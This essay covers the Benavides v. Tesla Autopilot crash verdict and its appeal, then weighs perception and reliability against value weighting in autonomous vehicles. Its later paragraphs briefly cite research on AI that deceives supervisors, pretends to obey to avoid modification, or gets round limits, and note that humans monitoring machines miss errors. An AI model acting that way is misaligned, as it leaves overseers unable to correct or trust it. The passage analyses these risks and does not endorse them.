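On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. While he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

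McGee told the jury he had trusted the technology too much. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let him use Autopilot on a road it wasn't designed for, had done too little to check that he was watching, and had encouraged drivers to expect too much of it. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

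In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It put the couple's losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported the company's first attempt to overturn the verdict, which Judge Beth Bloom rejected in February 2026.

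Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury found the driver mainly to blame. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. That cap would be about $128 million if the court used Tesla's share of the compensation.

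The percentages of fault divide responsibility for the couple's losses, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved. A manufacturer that expects drivers to stop paying attention, and leaves out a safeguard against it, can therefore deserve punishment even when the driver, as here, is more at fault. It is harder to say whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough, and the appeal court may disagree with the jury.

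The Chamber also objects to any legal duty to fit safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court accepts this, carmakers will have less reason to restrict driver assistance to suitable roads before their competitors do. A driverless taxi would have no driver to take two-thirds of the blame, as McGee did, although a jury could still assign some to another driver or a pedestrian.

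### Would concern for people help?

These barriers leave the machine's objective unchanged, but designers could also change the objective to give great weight to human welfare. That weight would change the machine's choices even if it felt nothing. This would correct errors that arise because the objective omits people, as when the planner drove past a school at top speed. It would also have favored braking hard in Uber's test car, even when it was too late to avoid Elaine Herzberg.

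It would do much less about a person whom the software hasn't recognised. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the software's estimate of the chance that someone is in its path, *H* is the harm of hitting them and *C* is the cost of a needless stop. If the designers set *H* at 100,000 times *C*, the car brakes when *p* is above 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the software mistakes a person in dark clothing for a shadow and puts *p* at 1 in a million. The car drives on, however much its designers wanted it to protect people.

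Raising *H* to 10 million times *C* would make the car brake for the person, but also for every real shadow with the same estimate. If the estimates are accurate on average, the car would make a million needless stops for each person it avoided. A better sensor that could tell the person from a shadow would save that person without those stops.

Concern for people is more useful when the software can detect its own uncertainty. A car that gives people's safety a high weight will slow down if it can't tell what is behind a parked van. In an unfamiliar situation, though, the software may assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, as the Go program KataGo did in games it was about to lose. Human drivers have the same limitation, since caring about a child doesn't help a driver avoid one they haven't seen.

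Some researchers would nevertheless put values first. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives 12 arguments for human oversight, and seven concern bad values, including deception and pretending to obey to avoid modification. Putting values before perception makes sense for a capable planner, because if its objective were harmful, better perception would make it more dangerous. It could use what it perceived to get round a limit or deceive a supervisor.

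Adewumi and colleagues call an AI "fully autonomous" only if it can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A robotaxi follows objectives that its company has set, so their strongest arguments hardly apply to it. Their remedy, human oversight, is also less effective than it sounds. The experiments on attention suggest that a person watching a fast and usually reliable machine will miss many of its errors, and a deceptive machine would be even harder to supervise.

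The case for putting reliability first is that the machines that have killed people in cars and airliners had no plan to harm anyone, and investigators could usually name a design change that would have helped. Reliability also matters when giving AI good values, because developers do this largely through training, and trained behaviour can fail in situations the training didn't cover. A robotaxi company with money for one more project would probably prevent more injuries by testing its cars in snow than by refining how much weight their software gives to pedestrians' safety. The choice is harder for a developer that gives an AI agent access to bank accounts or a power company's network, because an agent with good objectives can still delete the wrong file, while greater reliability would only help an agent pursue a bad objective more efficiently.
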